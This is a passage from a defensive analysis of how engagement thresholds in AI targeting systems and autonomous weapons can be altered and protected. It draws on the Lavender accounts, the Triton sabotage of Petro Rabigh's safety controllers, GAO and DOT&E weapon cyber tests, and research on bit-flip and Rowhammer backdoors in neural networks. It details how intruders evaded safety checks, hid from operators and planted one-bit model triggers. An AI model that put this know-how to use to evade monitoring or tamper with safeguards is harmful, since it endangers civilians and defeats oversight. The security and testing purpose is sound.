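A change that an officer makes under pressure for more targets is harder to classify. "Tampering" fits someone without authority over the threshold, or someone who hides the change from those who have it, and B. described neither. "Lawful command" fits an officer who has the authority and a reason connected with the targets, if the attacks remain within the law. Better intelligence from another source might be such a reason, since it could make up for a lower rating.

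A shortage of targets is not a legitimate reason to lower the threshold. It does not make anyone on the list more likely to be a militant, or make missing a militant more harmful. The formula for choosing a threshold gives a higher one for less important targets, and the officers thought these targets were unimportant. One called them "garbage targets", and another said that the army did not want to waste expensive bombs on them. If B.'s account is accurate and his unit did have the authority to lower the threshold, it misused that authority by doing so to get more targets on a quiet day.

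B. defended the use of ratings, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable argument for a fixed standard, but it is much weaker if people in the same state of mind can move the threshold whenever they need more targets.

Approval also does not make an attack legal. Army rules may authorise a general to set the threshold, but his approval cannot make a civilian a lawful target. Whether particular strikes were unlawful depends on what the attackers knew about each person and the people nearby, which neither account includes.

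### Who should approve a lower threshold

American practice on civilian casualties offers a possible model, because exceeding the limit required approval from someone well above the unit that wanted the strike. +972 Magazine cites General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, who said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. For a strike on a low-level enemy commander, the usual limit was zero.

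An army could treat thresholds similarly. A unit using a system like Lavender could raise the threshold on its own, but only a higher headquarters could lower it, after hearing from a legal adviser and from someone who had tested the system at the new value. The approving officer's superiors should not judge him by the number of targets. For a weapon that defends a town against missiles, raising the threshold should need approval too.

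The record of each change should contain the old and new thresholds, the definition of a target, the area and period covered, and the measured error rate at the new value. It should also show who asked for the change, who agreed and why. To work out what harm the change had done, investigators would need a list of every person or object that met the threshold only because of it. Each approval should also expire at a set time, because a threshold lowered for one difficult day may otherwise stay low for the rest of the war.

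### What could restrain someone with authority

A digital signature doesn't stop an officer in charge from changing the threshold, since he either holds the key or can order whoever holds it to sign. At most, the signature would make him hesitate, because he could not easily deny the decision later.

Requiring a second approver would prevent one officer from acting alone under pressure. The approver should come from outside the unit, because a colleague in the same room hears the same demands. Reviewing threshold changes is more manageable than checking individual targets, since changes should be rare and each may affect thousands of people. A hundred analysts working ten hours a day would need 37 days to spend even an hour examining each of 37,000 marked people. A few people might be able to review one proposed change carefully in an afternoon.

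But outsiders can approve a looser threshold too. According to one officer, the army's international law department gave "sweeping approval" for killing more civilians alongside each junior militant than it had ever accepted before. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category. If the officer is right, a second approver who shares the army's aims and mood may agree to a change he would have refused a month earlier.

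A permitted range lets people set limits before a war, when nobody is demanding targets. But commanders may change the range. B. said that the number of civilians the army allowed his unit to kill with each junior militant fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. The range would be harder to change if each change required a new version of the weapon's software and a new round of tests. Even then, the range would not stop commanders from broadening the definition of a target, so that definition and the training data need the same protection.

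If people outside the unit can promptly read a log of threshold changes, they may be able to reverse a change before it does much harm, although the log cannot block it. The unit must not be able to edit the log, and at least one reader must be able to suspend the new threshold. Armies have good reason to keep thresholds secret, because an enemy who knew them could adapt, so the readers would probably be military lawyers, inspectors or members of a parliamentary committee with security clearance.

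All these measures would be easier to enforce in an autonomous weapon than in a system like Lavender. Designers can build the weapon to reject unapproved settings, but an officer working from a list can add names by hand, as the officer with the 1,200 targets did.

### Suppliers

A supplier may also have authorised access to a military system. The extent of such access was at issue in a 2026 dispute between the US Department of War (the Department of Defense) and the AI company Anthropic. The Department excluded Anthropic as a supply chain risk after it refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its language model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In a court filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the Department argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its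 behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that its "red lines" were being crossed. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) replied that the company has no access to Claude after deployment in the Department's classified systems and no technical means to disable or alter it. It said that Anthropic can influence a model only before deployment, and that the government tests every model first. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found in August that the government had not rebutted this evidence, and noted that updating Claude means replacing it with a newly trained model. In September, a federal appeals court, ruling under a different law, upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority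 answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the Department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". A weapon's supplier could likewise change what the weapon attacks by delivering a new model, although the case did not concern a weapon's threshold. The supplier could do this unintentionally, because a new model may give 0.95 to objects that the old one scored at 0.80. Approval of a threshold should therefore lapse whenever the army replaces the model.

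## Triton in 2017: sabotage of a plant's safety controllers

In 2017, intruders used malware that researchers call Triton, Trisis or HatMan to take control of the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They had no authority over the plant, whereas the armies that used Patriot and Lavender controlled the settings themselves. A safety controller is a computer that shuts a plant down when a reading, such as pressure or temperature, passes a set limit. Someone who reprograms it can prevent the shutdown without touching the sensors or the machinery, just as someone can change an engagement threshold without altering the recognition model.

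Triton is therefore the closest documented parallel to tampering with a protected threshold. It is only an analogy, because the plant had no weapon or confidence scores, and nobody has reported that the intruders changed a particular limit.

### Two shutdowns

Most accounts identify the plant as Petro Rabigh, a refinery and chemical complex on the Red Sea. The US indictment does not name it, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed the refinery in Saudi Arabia. The plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by the French company Schneider Electric, were separate from the control system that ran the plant day to day. A 2019 E&E News reconstruction of the intrusion, based on interviews and unpublished documents, compares them to a household circuit breaker because they act without waiting for a person's approval.

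The intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017 through a badly configured firewall, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022), which compiles public reports. Around 29 May they reached an engineering workstation connected to the safety controllers. On 2 June one controller shut down and halted the refinery. Schneider's engineers tested the controller on site, took it back to their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. They blamed a mechanical fault, and the refinery restarted after a week, while the intruders were still in its network.

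The second shutdown came at 7.43 p.m. on 4 August. The engineers in the control room had seen nothing abnormal on their screens or in the plant. This time investigators looked beyond the controllers, noticed unusual traffic between normally separate networks, and found the malware. Early reports were of two infected systems, but Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped with the response, later said there were six, according to Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019).

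The August shutdown lasted ten days and caused no physical damage. Idaho National Laboratory puts the lost revenue at about $938,000, which seems low for what the laboratory calls a complete shutdown. E&E News reports that the company's sales exceeded $9 billion a year, or about $25 million a day, and that only part of the complex went offline.

### What the intruders could change

*HatMan* (2017), by ICS-CERT, the US government's response team for industrial control systems, reports that the malware let its users read and alter a controller's memory and run their own programs on it. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) describes this as complete remote control of the safety system. The intruders could presumably have raised a limit, made the controller ignore it, or shut the plant down at any time. On a weapon,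 the equivalent would be access to both the policy file and the program that reads it.

The changes affected only the controllers' working memory. Each controller also held a permanent copy of its basic software that nobody could rewrite, so an integrity check of that copy would have passed while the controller was running something else. A weapon needs a check of the threshold and program it has loaded, as well as of the files in storage. That evidence was hard to get from the plant's controllers. An expert quoted in Fox Business' *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* said that owners who discover an intrusion may have to take the system apart to learn whether anyone altered its code. Attestation could provide the evidence more easily.

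Disabling a safety controller does no harm by itself. ICS-CERT points out that a plant running correctly will keep doing so, and that people get hurt only if the process also goes wrong. At Petro Rabigh, investigators thought the intruders also had access to the control system, so the intruders might have been able to make the process go wrong themselves. Lowering an autonomous weapon's engagement threshold can cause harm without a second fault.

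The operators might also have had no warning. The Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns Targeting Critical Infrastructure Worldwide*, which summarises the indictment, says the conspirators designed Triton to make the plant run unsafely while it appeared to run normally. Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant and came to light in 2010, had similarly shown operators recorded readings from normal running. A crew likewise cannot rely on a weapon's own display to confirm its threshold, because whoever changed the threshold may also have changed the display.

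### What the intruders wanted

The indictment, which the Department of Justice unsealed on 24 March 2022, charges Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. It alleges that he and others wanted the ability to damage the refinery and injure people nearby. These allegations have not been proven in court. The security company FireEye, which investigated the intrusion, had publicly linked it to the same institute in 2018. FireEye said it had no specific evidence that the institute developed Triton itself, but inferred from the institute's expertise that it could have.

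The shutdowns were almost certainly accidents. Andrew Kling, Schneider's director of cybersecurity, said so in Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported* (2018), and E&E News's sources thought the intruders had meant to keep their access and wait for the right moment. Their ultimate aim is much less clear. Computing's *Saudi oil refinery cyber-attack intended to trigger explosion, claims report* cites a *New York Times* account that investigators suspected sabotage and possibly an explosion. A Moscow political analyst told E&E News that a Kremlin order to attack a Saudi plant would have been strange, given the good relations between the two governments. Other observers suggested that the intruders were using the refinery to practise for an attack elsewhere.

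The intruders' later actions fit that suggestion but don't prove it. They returned to the company's network to read how the plant had responded to the shutdown. Between February and July 2018, according to the indictment, they researched similar refineries in the United States and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. In 2019 FireEye reported finding the same group inside a second critical facility. The intruders had prepared the means to cause serious damage, but nobody outside the group knows whether they had decided to do so.

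### The key switch

Each Triconex controller has a key switch on its front panel. The controller does not accept a new program while the key is in the RUN position. To load one, someone has to turn the key to PROGRAM. This is a form of physical write protection, since an intruder on the network cannot change the memory unless someone at the device turns the key.

At Petro Rabigh, staff had left the key in PROGRAM on some controllers. According to Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm*, the intruders found that some controllers needed a turn of the key, and they installed the malware on others that did not. E&E News reports that they could overwrite only the controllers left in PROGRAM. The write protection therefore worked where staff had switched it on.

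SecurityWeek reported that Schneider stressed this point, saying the malware would have failed if the plant had followed recommended procedures, but also acknowledged a flaw in some older controllers. Schneider had an obvious interest in emphasising its customer's mistakes, particularly because its own engineers had missed the intrusion when they examined a controller in June. But the investigators' account of the keys matches Schneider's. Schneider fixed the flaw in a new version in June 2018, and nearly four years later the FBI warned that vulnerable older versions were still in use.

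Staff may leave the key in PROGRAM when they shouldn't, simply to save effort the next time they reprogram the controller. Reprogramming means a visit to the controller's cabinet, and ICS-CERT notes that plants change and that some safety systems need reprogramming fairly often. The crew of an autonomous weapon would face the same temptation if a single switch protected everything in its memory, because they may need to load a new route before every mission. The engagement threshold and the list of target types should change much less often, so they could have a separate switch that only a depot can unlock.

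Turning the key back would not have removed the intruders, because they could use the malware, once installed, whatever the key's position. This suggests that the controller relied at least partly on its own software to enforce the key's setting. A better switch for a weapon would physically disconnect the circuit that writes to the memory storing the threshold, so that even altered software could not bypass it. Neither kind of switch stops a dishonest maintainer or someone who has captured the weapon if they have the key.

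### Comparison between processors

A Triconex controller has several main processors that do the same work, so it can continue if one breaks down. The processors also check one another. In August the program code on the redundant processors failed a validation check, and the controllers shut the plant down, according to FireEye's statement in ITPro's *TRITON malware threatens industrial machinery with physical damage*. This check did more to expose the intrusion than any other safeguard at the plant.

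Comparing the processors worked partly by luck. The FBI attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malware, and Kling thought that nobody would have noticed the malware if the plant had not shut down. Comparison is a good way to find a failing chip, because a random fault is unlikely to affect every processor identically. But an intruder can put the same altered program on all the processors, and the copies will then match. ICS-CERT warned in 2017 that it had no reason to think the malware's creators had left the bugs unfixed.

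Two computers on a weapon could likewise agree that the threshold is 0.60 when the approved value is 0.95. Comparing processors therefore cannot replace an integrity check on each computer. The two methods work well together, since an intruder who alters one computer and its integrity check must still make the other computer's threshold match.

A controller had also detected a fault in June and shut the plant down within minutes, two months before anyone understood why. The engineers had looked for a broken part, and in CyberScoop's *Trisis investigator says Saudi plant outage could have been prevented* (2019), Gutmanis called the June investigation "insufficient" and "a missed opportunity". If a weapon goes into its safe state without an obvious reason, its maintainers should treat tampering as a possible cause and compare its loaded settings with the approved ones before returning it to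 service.

### Network separation

Schneider's instructions require customers to keep safety controllers on an isolated network. But Kling said the safety system at Petro Rabigh was connected to a buffer zone on the company's network. The plant had a firewall, but it was configured so poorly that the intruders got through.

Complete isolation is not always possible, because other programs at a plant may need live data from the safety controllers. In such cases, the FBI recommends a one-way gateway, which lets data out but nothing in. A weapon could report its status to its crew through a similar device, but it would still need a separately protected route for new settings.

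Digital signatures could protect an engagement threshold from unauthorised changes, but only if the secret key is somewhere an intruder can't reach. Newer Triconex controllers could require a signature on new programs, which ICS-CERT considered a stopgap at best. The signing credentials were on the programming workstation, so an intruder who controlled the workstation could sign an altered program. An army that kept its signing key on the laptop used to plan missions would have the same problem.

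### The alarm for an open switch

Schneider's standard instructions also call for an alarm to be shown to operators whenever a key is in PROGRAM, according to ICS-CERT's *Schneider Electric Triconex Tricon (Update B)*. Neither Kling nor the FBI mentions whether Petro Rabigh had set one up. Either the plant had no such alarm, or staff did not act on it for as long as the keys stayed in PROGRAM. Control room staff thought everything looked normal on 4 August, which fits either possibility, because people stop noticing an alarm that has been on for weeks.

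For a weapon, an alarm is probably too weak. The designers could instead prevent the weapon from arming while the switch protecting its threshold is open, so that the crew has to close the switch before every launch. This would sometimes be inconvenient, but the crew could not carry on with the switch open, as they could if they got used to an alarm.

### How far the parallel goes

An intruder who wants to cause an explosion at a plant has to stop the safety controller from acting to make the plant safer, whereas one who wants an autonomous weapon to kill civilians has to make it use force more readily. A check that shuts everything down when there is doubt therefore suits both systems, as long as doing nothing is safe.

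Stopping the plant at Petro Rabigh was expensive but physically harmless. A drone that hunts trucks is fairly similar before launch, because its crew can leave it on the ground and lose only a mission. A safe state is harder to find once the drone is flying with explosives on board. Even if it attacks nothing, it has to come down somewhere, and the drone in Zaporizhzhia killed three people when it hit a building.

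The parallel is weakest for a weapon that protects people from attack, such as an air defence battery, because people can die if it holds fire. An enemy who cannot lower the battery's threshold might corrupt it instead, since a failed check would switch the battery off. Triton's users twice stopped a refinery by mistake, and an attacker could deliberately stop a battery in the same way. Asking an operator to take over would be better than holding fire, if there is an operator with enough time and information to decide.

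Investigators of a tampered drone would also have less to examine than those at Petro Rabigh. The plant's controllers survived both shutdowns, and specialists could collect evidence from them and from the workstations even though the intruders had deleted some of their files. A drone that explodes on its target destroys its memory, including any sign that someone lowered the threshold, so its crew should keep the attestation record from before launch.

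## What security testers found in United States weapon systems

Military testers have found weaknesses in American weapons comparable to those at Petro Rabigh, a civilian plant, including guessable passwords, known but unfixed faults and crews who overlooked warnings. The public reports of these tests rarely name the weapon or the setting affected. They are good evidence that people could gain access to the software of weapons, but not that anyone has tampered with an engagement threshold.

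### The 2018 study

*Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. GAO staff read reports of security tests that the Department of Defense carried out on selected weapons between 2012 and 2017, and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. Nearly all the major programmes that went through operational tests in those years had vulnerabilities serious enough to endanger their missions.

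A two-person team got into a weapon system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, where it could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data. Someone would need that ability to lower a threshold in a policy file, but GAO does not say whether the data included targeting settings.

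Passwords were a common problem. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A test official told GAO that such times mean little, because a determined adversary can spend months or years on a system. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which testers looked up online.

Another system gave users different levels of access according to their jobs but did not encrypt its internal communications. An ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password in those communications and log in as the administrator. On such a system, a rule that only one senior officer may change the threshold gives little protection, because the system can't distinguish the officer from someone using the officer's password. A digital signature made with a key that the army keeps elsewhere would protect the threshold better.

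Programme staff already knew about some of the faults. In one case they had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in an earlier assessment, and the new test team used the same vulnerabilities to take control of the system. Officials said they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place. Delay can be easier to justify when a patch needs testing, because a bad patch to a missile is much more dangerous than a bad patch to an email system. One programme was supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but fully testing a patch could take months. An army that discovers a way round a threshold's protection may therefore need a temporary measure, such as having an operator approve each target until the repair is ready.

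One system kept out remote users satisfactorily but failed against insiders, who have an account and physical access, and against "near-siders", who have physical access but no account, such as visitors touring a ship. This is discouraging for threshold protection, because operators and maintainers are insiders and anyone who captures a weapon is at least a near-sider.

### Whether crews noticed

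One test team worked inside a system for several weeks, and nobody detected it. Another deliberately made no attempt to hide and still went unnoticed. On one system, the intrusion detection software correctly identified the testers' activity, but its indicator was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. Staff at Petro Rabigh may have stopped noticing an alarm for the same reason. Other systems recorded the testers' actions in logs that operators did not read.

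Testers also rebooted a system to interrupt its mission. The operators did not suspect an attack, because the system often crashed without explanation.

Noticing an intrusion did not always help. In one test, operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round these measures. In another, operators needed outside help to restore the weapon.

A lowered threshold would probably be harder to notice than a reboot, because the weapon would keep working. It would attack more often, and its crew could wrongly assume that the area contains more targets.

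### Whether the tests were realistic

Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems nobody had tested. Officials from one agency had no test results to support this and instead listed the security controls they had installed. Such a list is not enough, since the system with unencrypted passwords had an access control that testers could still defeat.

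Officials whose systems had failed tests sometimes questioned the results. They complained that testers had asked the programme for design details and had more information and access than an adversary would. Test organisations and the National Security Agency replied that real adversaries have more time and money than testers, and that the extra access lets a short test imitate a more capable attacker.

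The officials' complaint is fair for outsiders, because a test that begins with inside access can't show how likely a foreign hacker is to gain that access. But the complaint is weak when applied to changing a threshold, because a maintainer or supplier already has inside access.

In other ways, the tests were less demanding than a real attack would be. Most lasted between a few days and a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. Testers mostly used basic to moderate techniques and did not look for counterfeit parts. In one case, they could not attack the contractor's corporate network, although the weapon depended on it.

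GAO's examples do not show how common each fault was. Each example comes from a different system, and GAO left out details so that readers could not identify the weapons. Programmes may also have fixed some faults before the weapons entered service.

### Test results since 2018

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees realistic tests of major weapons and reports to Congress. In fiscal year 2023, DOT&E found that relatively simple cyberattacks by radio had caused critical disruptions to missions. Attackers can get in through a radio or radar receiver even when a weapon has no direct internet connection. Some of the officials in GAO's study had felt safe because their weapons had no such connection. A drone without an antenna, like those recovered in Zaporizhzhia, is much less exposed to attacks by radio, but a maintainer with a laptop could still tamper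 with it.

Realistic tests need crews at work as well as equipment, and DOT&E's *2024 Annual Report* describes using training and exercises as a source of test data. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), six of the 12 systems assessed for survivability passed, two passed partially and four failed, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. In the previous nine years, only 40 of 132 had passed, or 30%. The rise to 50% is weak evidence of progress, because two fewer passes would have reduced it to 33%, and survivability also covers physical attack.

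DOT&E also ran more than 70 cyber assessments of military commands and networks that year. Its red teams, authorised hackers who imitate an enemy, were finding it harder to gain and keep access. Defences have probably improved, but DOT&E also says the red teams need more resources, which may explain some of the difficulty. Navy ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, which suggests that crews can learn to notice intrusions. DOT&E credits the increase to specialist defenders who worked with the crews and gave them prepared responses before each assessment.

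Unlike GAO in 2018, DOT&E names many of the weapons it assesses, but it puts most of the cyber findings in classified reports. It says publicly, for example, that a new infrared sensor pod adds no cyber risk to the F/A-18 fighter, but not how testers established this. DOT&E also lists as a limitation that some networks and subsystems were off-limits to cyber testers that year. A weapon could therefore pass its test with its engagement threshold stored in one of them.

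Outsiders may also find it harder to follow these results over time. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, reports that DOT&E removed website links to annual reports going back 25 years. POGO has archived the reports.

DOT&E has shrunk since May 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to reorganise and cut its civilian staff. The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorised civilian posts that May, 30 in June and 45 the following January. The programme that runs the cyber assessments went from ten posts to five, then back up to nine. The number of weapons and other programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, partly because the office merged some entries on its list.

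Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the remaining staff have to cover more programmes, including some in fields where they lack expertise. If a programme never tests whether its threshold is protected, there are now fewer people outside the programme who might object.

### The Army's command network

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control, or NGC2, is a command network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with live data. In a memo dated 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer, described "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls" in the NGC2 prototype, according to Pomerleau, in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*. NGC2 is not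 an autonomous weapon, and nobody has reported that it stores an engagement threshold.

The Army had given the defence company Anduril $100 million in July to build the prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms. According to the Reuters journalist Mike Stone, Chiulli wrote that "we cannot control who sees what", and that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype 'Very High Risk'* adds that any authorised user could reach all the data, the system kept no log of users' activity, and several applications from other companies had severe vulnerabilities. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the prototype as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting, undetectable access.

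On a weapon, these weaknesses would undermine most ways of protecting an engagement threshold. An army that can't control access can't restrict threshold changes to particular officers. Without a log, investigators can't establish who lowered the threshold, and if nobody can verify the software, the weapon may not be using the approved threshold. However, the published findings on access concern who could see data, and a user who can read a setting can't necessarily change it.

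Anduril told Reuters that the memo reflected "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Palantir's statement is compatible with the memo, because Chiulli was assessing the whole system, including other companies' applications. The Army said it had mitigated several of the risks. Its chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said that most problems took only days or weeks to resolve and that one application still needed work, according to Particle.news.

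These quick repairs suggest that some of the faults were unfinished work on an early prototype rather than flaws in its basic design. According to BNN Bloomberg (2025), Anduril had boasted of having a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after it won the contract, so it may have built the functions it wanted to demonstrate before the access controls. But the Army and both companies had an interest in calling the problems solved, so a second assessment by people outside the project would be more convincing than their statements.

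Field trials continued in the meantime. Soldiers fired M777 howitzers in an exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, on 16 September, eleven days after the memo's date, and a second exercise followed in October, according to Washington Technology's *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time* (2025). The Army awarded the first major contract after the prototype in June 2026, choosing Anduril, with Palantir, to provide the network's common data layer (Breaking Defense, 2026).

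### How to test the protection of a threshold

GAO notes that cyber tests normally examine whether a system keeps intruders out, whether its users detect them, and how those users respond and recover. A test of threshold protection could examine the same things, starting with a tester who has a maintainer's account, tools and physical access.

The tester would try to make a disarmed weapon act on an unapproved threshold, for example 0.60 instead of 0.95. The tester may alter the program instead of the policy file, so the best way to judge the result is to show the weapon recorded images of objects that the approved model scores at about 0.80. If the weapon decides to attack them, the tester has succeeded, whatever number is in the file. Other testers should try the same thing with an operator's access, through a supplier's update, and with a captured weapon but no account.

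One successful attack by testers is enough to show that the protection fails, since a method that works once will usually work again. Failed attacks are harder to interpret, because testers' attempts are not a random sample of what an enemy might try. The rule of thumb for error rates, 3 divided by the number of trials, therefore does not apply. If a team fails for two weeks, the army knows only that this team did not find a way in during that time.

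The rule is more useful for measuring whether crews notice a changed threshold. Testers could change the threshold on some weapons without warning, leave others alone, and ask crews to carry out their normal checks before launch. To claim with 95% confidence that crews miss fewer than 10% of changes, testers would need crews to catch the change on about 30 altered weapons without a miss. They need the unaltered weapons too, because otherwise a crew that reported every weapon as altered would get a perfect score. Some changes should raise the threshold, because a crew may assume a weapon that attacks nothing has flown over an empty area.

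Testers should measure both the time from the change until the crew stops using the weapon and the time from then until the weapon is back in service with settings the crew has verified. A lowered threshold causes false engagements only until the crew stops using the weapon. In the invented example near the start, lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.60 added about 46 false engagements per 1,000 objects. If a unit's weapons passed over 100 objects a day and nobody noticed for two weeks, the change would cause about 64 false engagements. If the crew noticed within a day, it would cause four or five. The second period matters because the unit loses missions while the weapon is out of service. Testers should also record whether the crew needed outside help.

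Testers should also find out how easily someone can force a weapon into its safe state by corrupting the threshold. In some of the tests GAO reviewed, merely scanning a system made parts of it shut down, and one test had to stop for safety reasons.

### What the official guidance asks for

American guidance in force in 2025 and 2026 partly provides for such a test. The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational cyber tests to include representative users and a realistic environment. The users may include operators, maintainers, administrators and the help desk, "as applicable". A programme could therefore involve maintainers without giving a tester their access and asking him to misuse it. A further manual, the Department of Defense's *Realistic Full Spectrum Survivability and Lethality Testing* (2024), took effect in December 2024.

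The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), or DoW Manual 5000.103, took effect on 25 February 2026. It sets procedures for cyber tests during development, when faults are cheaper to fix. AFACPO's *MPM Update* outlines the process. Teams assess the threat, map where an intruder could get in, identify critical functions, judge the risk to the mission and run tests focused on the mission. Whether the tests reach the engagement threshold probably depends on the analysis of critical functions. Teams would put the threshold near the top if they started from the harm of a false engagement, but could leave it out if they saw it as one setting among hundreds.

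According to AFACPO, the process also assesses cyber resilience, which GAO describes as keeping a system's key parts working during an attack, perhaps at reduced capacity. A weapon with a lowered threshold keeps working, so a resilience test could miss the change. Autonomous weapons also have their own rules, including Directive 3000.09 and DoD Manual 5000.101.

DOT&E could ask for a threshold test without waiting for new guidance. It approved 87 individual test plans in fiscal 2025 and often attaches conditions to its approvals, for instance when a plan does not fully cover cyber and other non-physical threats. For an autonomous weapon on its oversight list, it could require, as a condition of approval, that a tester with a maintainer's access try to change the threshold.

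## Experiments on altered memory in neural networks

A weapon may load the approved threshold, pass its integrity check and still act on a different number later in the same mission. At start-up it copies the policy file from storage into working memory, and from then on the program reads the copy. Working memory holds each number as bits (ones and zeros), and a bit can change without any program writing to it. In *SANAI*, Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026) list low voltage, ageing, radiation and deliberate attack as causes. Checking the stored file will not reveal the change, because the file is still correct.

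Most research on such bit flips concerns the weights of neural networks, the millions of learned numbers that turn an image into a score. The experiments described here used standard test images and language tasks, and none involved weapons or engagement thresholds. But a threshold is also a number in memory, and the effect of a flip on it is easy to calculate.

### One bit in the threshold

Computers often store a number such as 0.95 in a standard 32-bit form, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. The value is

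(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction).

A threshold of 0.95 is stored with a sign of 0, an exponent of 126 and a fraction of 0.9, which gives 2^−1 × 1.9. In binary, 126 is 01111110. If the last of those eight bits flips, the exponent becomes 127 and the threshold becomes 1.9. No score is higher than 1, so the weapon never attacks. If the second-last bit flips instead, the exponent becomes 124 and the threshold becomes 2^−3 × 1.9, or 0.2375. The weapon then attacks objects that are unlikely to be targets according to its model. Under the formula for choosing a threshold, 0.2375 would be the right value if a missed target were about three times as bad as a false engagement.

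The most obvious check is whether the threshold lies between 0 and 1, which rejects 1.9 but accepts 0.2375. A narrower permitted range, such as the earlier example of 0.90 to 0.99, rejects both. The computer can also calculate a checksum, a short number derived from the stored bits, and compare it with a recorded value.

| Bit that flips | New threshold | Check for 0 to 1 | Permitted range | Checksum |
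|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last exponent bit | 1.9 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Second-last exponent bit | 0.2375 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Sign bit | −0.95 | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| First fraction bit | 0.70 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Fourth fraction bit | 0.981 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |

Checking that the threshold lies between 0 and 1 catches only three of the 32 possible single-bit flips. Checking it against the permitted range catches 12, including every flip in the exponent. The other 20 leave the threshold between about 0.94 and 0.98, which is wrong but not disastrous. A suitable checksum catches all 32 but, like a hash without a signature, is less useful against an intruder.

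Checking one number takes almost no time, so the weapon can repeat the check before every engagement. It can also keep three copies of the threshold, which takes eight extra bytes, and use the value on which at least two agree. If each copy independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted during a mission, the chance that at least two are corrupted is about three in a trillion. Voting does little against an intruder who can alter every copy, and the comparison between processors at Petro Rabigh had the same weakness.

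### Attacks on the weights and the program

A model's weights are harder to protect because there are so many of them. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) studied ResNet-18, an image-recognition network whose weights take up about 93 million bits. They searched for the most damaging bits to flip and found that flipping 13 was enough to reduce the network's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%. The test images came from 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

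Accidental faults are therefore much less dangerous to such a model than deliberate ones. However, the model stored its weights as 8-bit whole numbers, which limits how much one flip can change a weight. When Rakin and his colleagues used 32-bit weights, a single flip in the exponent of a randomly chosen weight could make the network useless.

They assumed that the attacker had full access to the weights and some sample images, but not to the training data. They reported simulations but no test on physical memory.

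A crew might well notice that a model had been reduced to guessing, but a later attack is much harder to notice. In *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection*, Li, Meng and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a model by flipping one bit. They used Rowhammer, a known way of changing bits in memory without writing to them. A model with a backdoor works normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in an image, and then gives the label that the attacker chose. Their attack, OneFlip, succeeded on an average of 99.6% of images containing the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by an average of only 0.06 percentage points.

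An army would struggle to find such a backdoor by testing the weapon on recorded images, because none of them would contain the trigger. An enemy could use the trigger to hide its own trucks or to make the weapon attack harmless vehicles. The published success rate is based on the labels the network chose, not on their scores, but a trigger that strongly favours one label would probably raise that label's score as well. It is less clear that the trigger would work outdoors. The researchers added it to digital images, whereas a pattern painted on a truck would have to work from different distances and angles, and through dust.

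Li, Meng and colleagues flipped real bits, but on two test machines rather than a weapon. To use OneFlip, an attacker must know the model's weights and run a program on the computer that holds them. An enemy could learn the weights from a captured weapon, as Ukrainian specialists presumably could have done with the drones from Zaporizhzhia. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) describes an attack that does not require knowing the weights.

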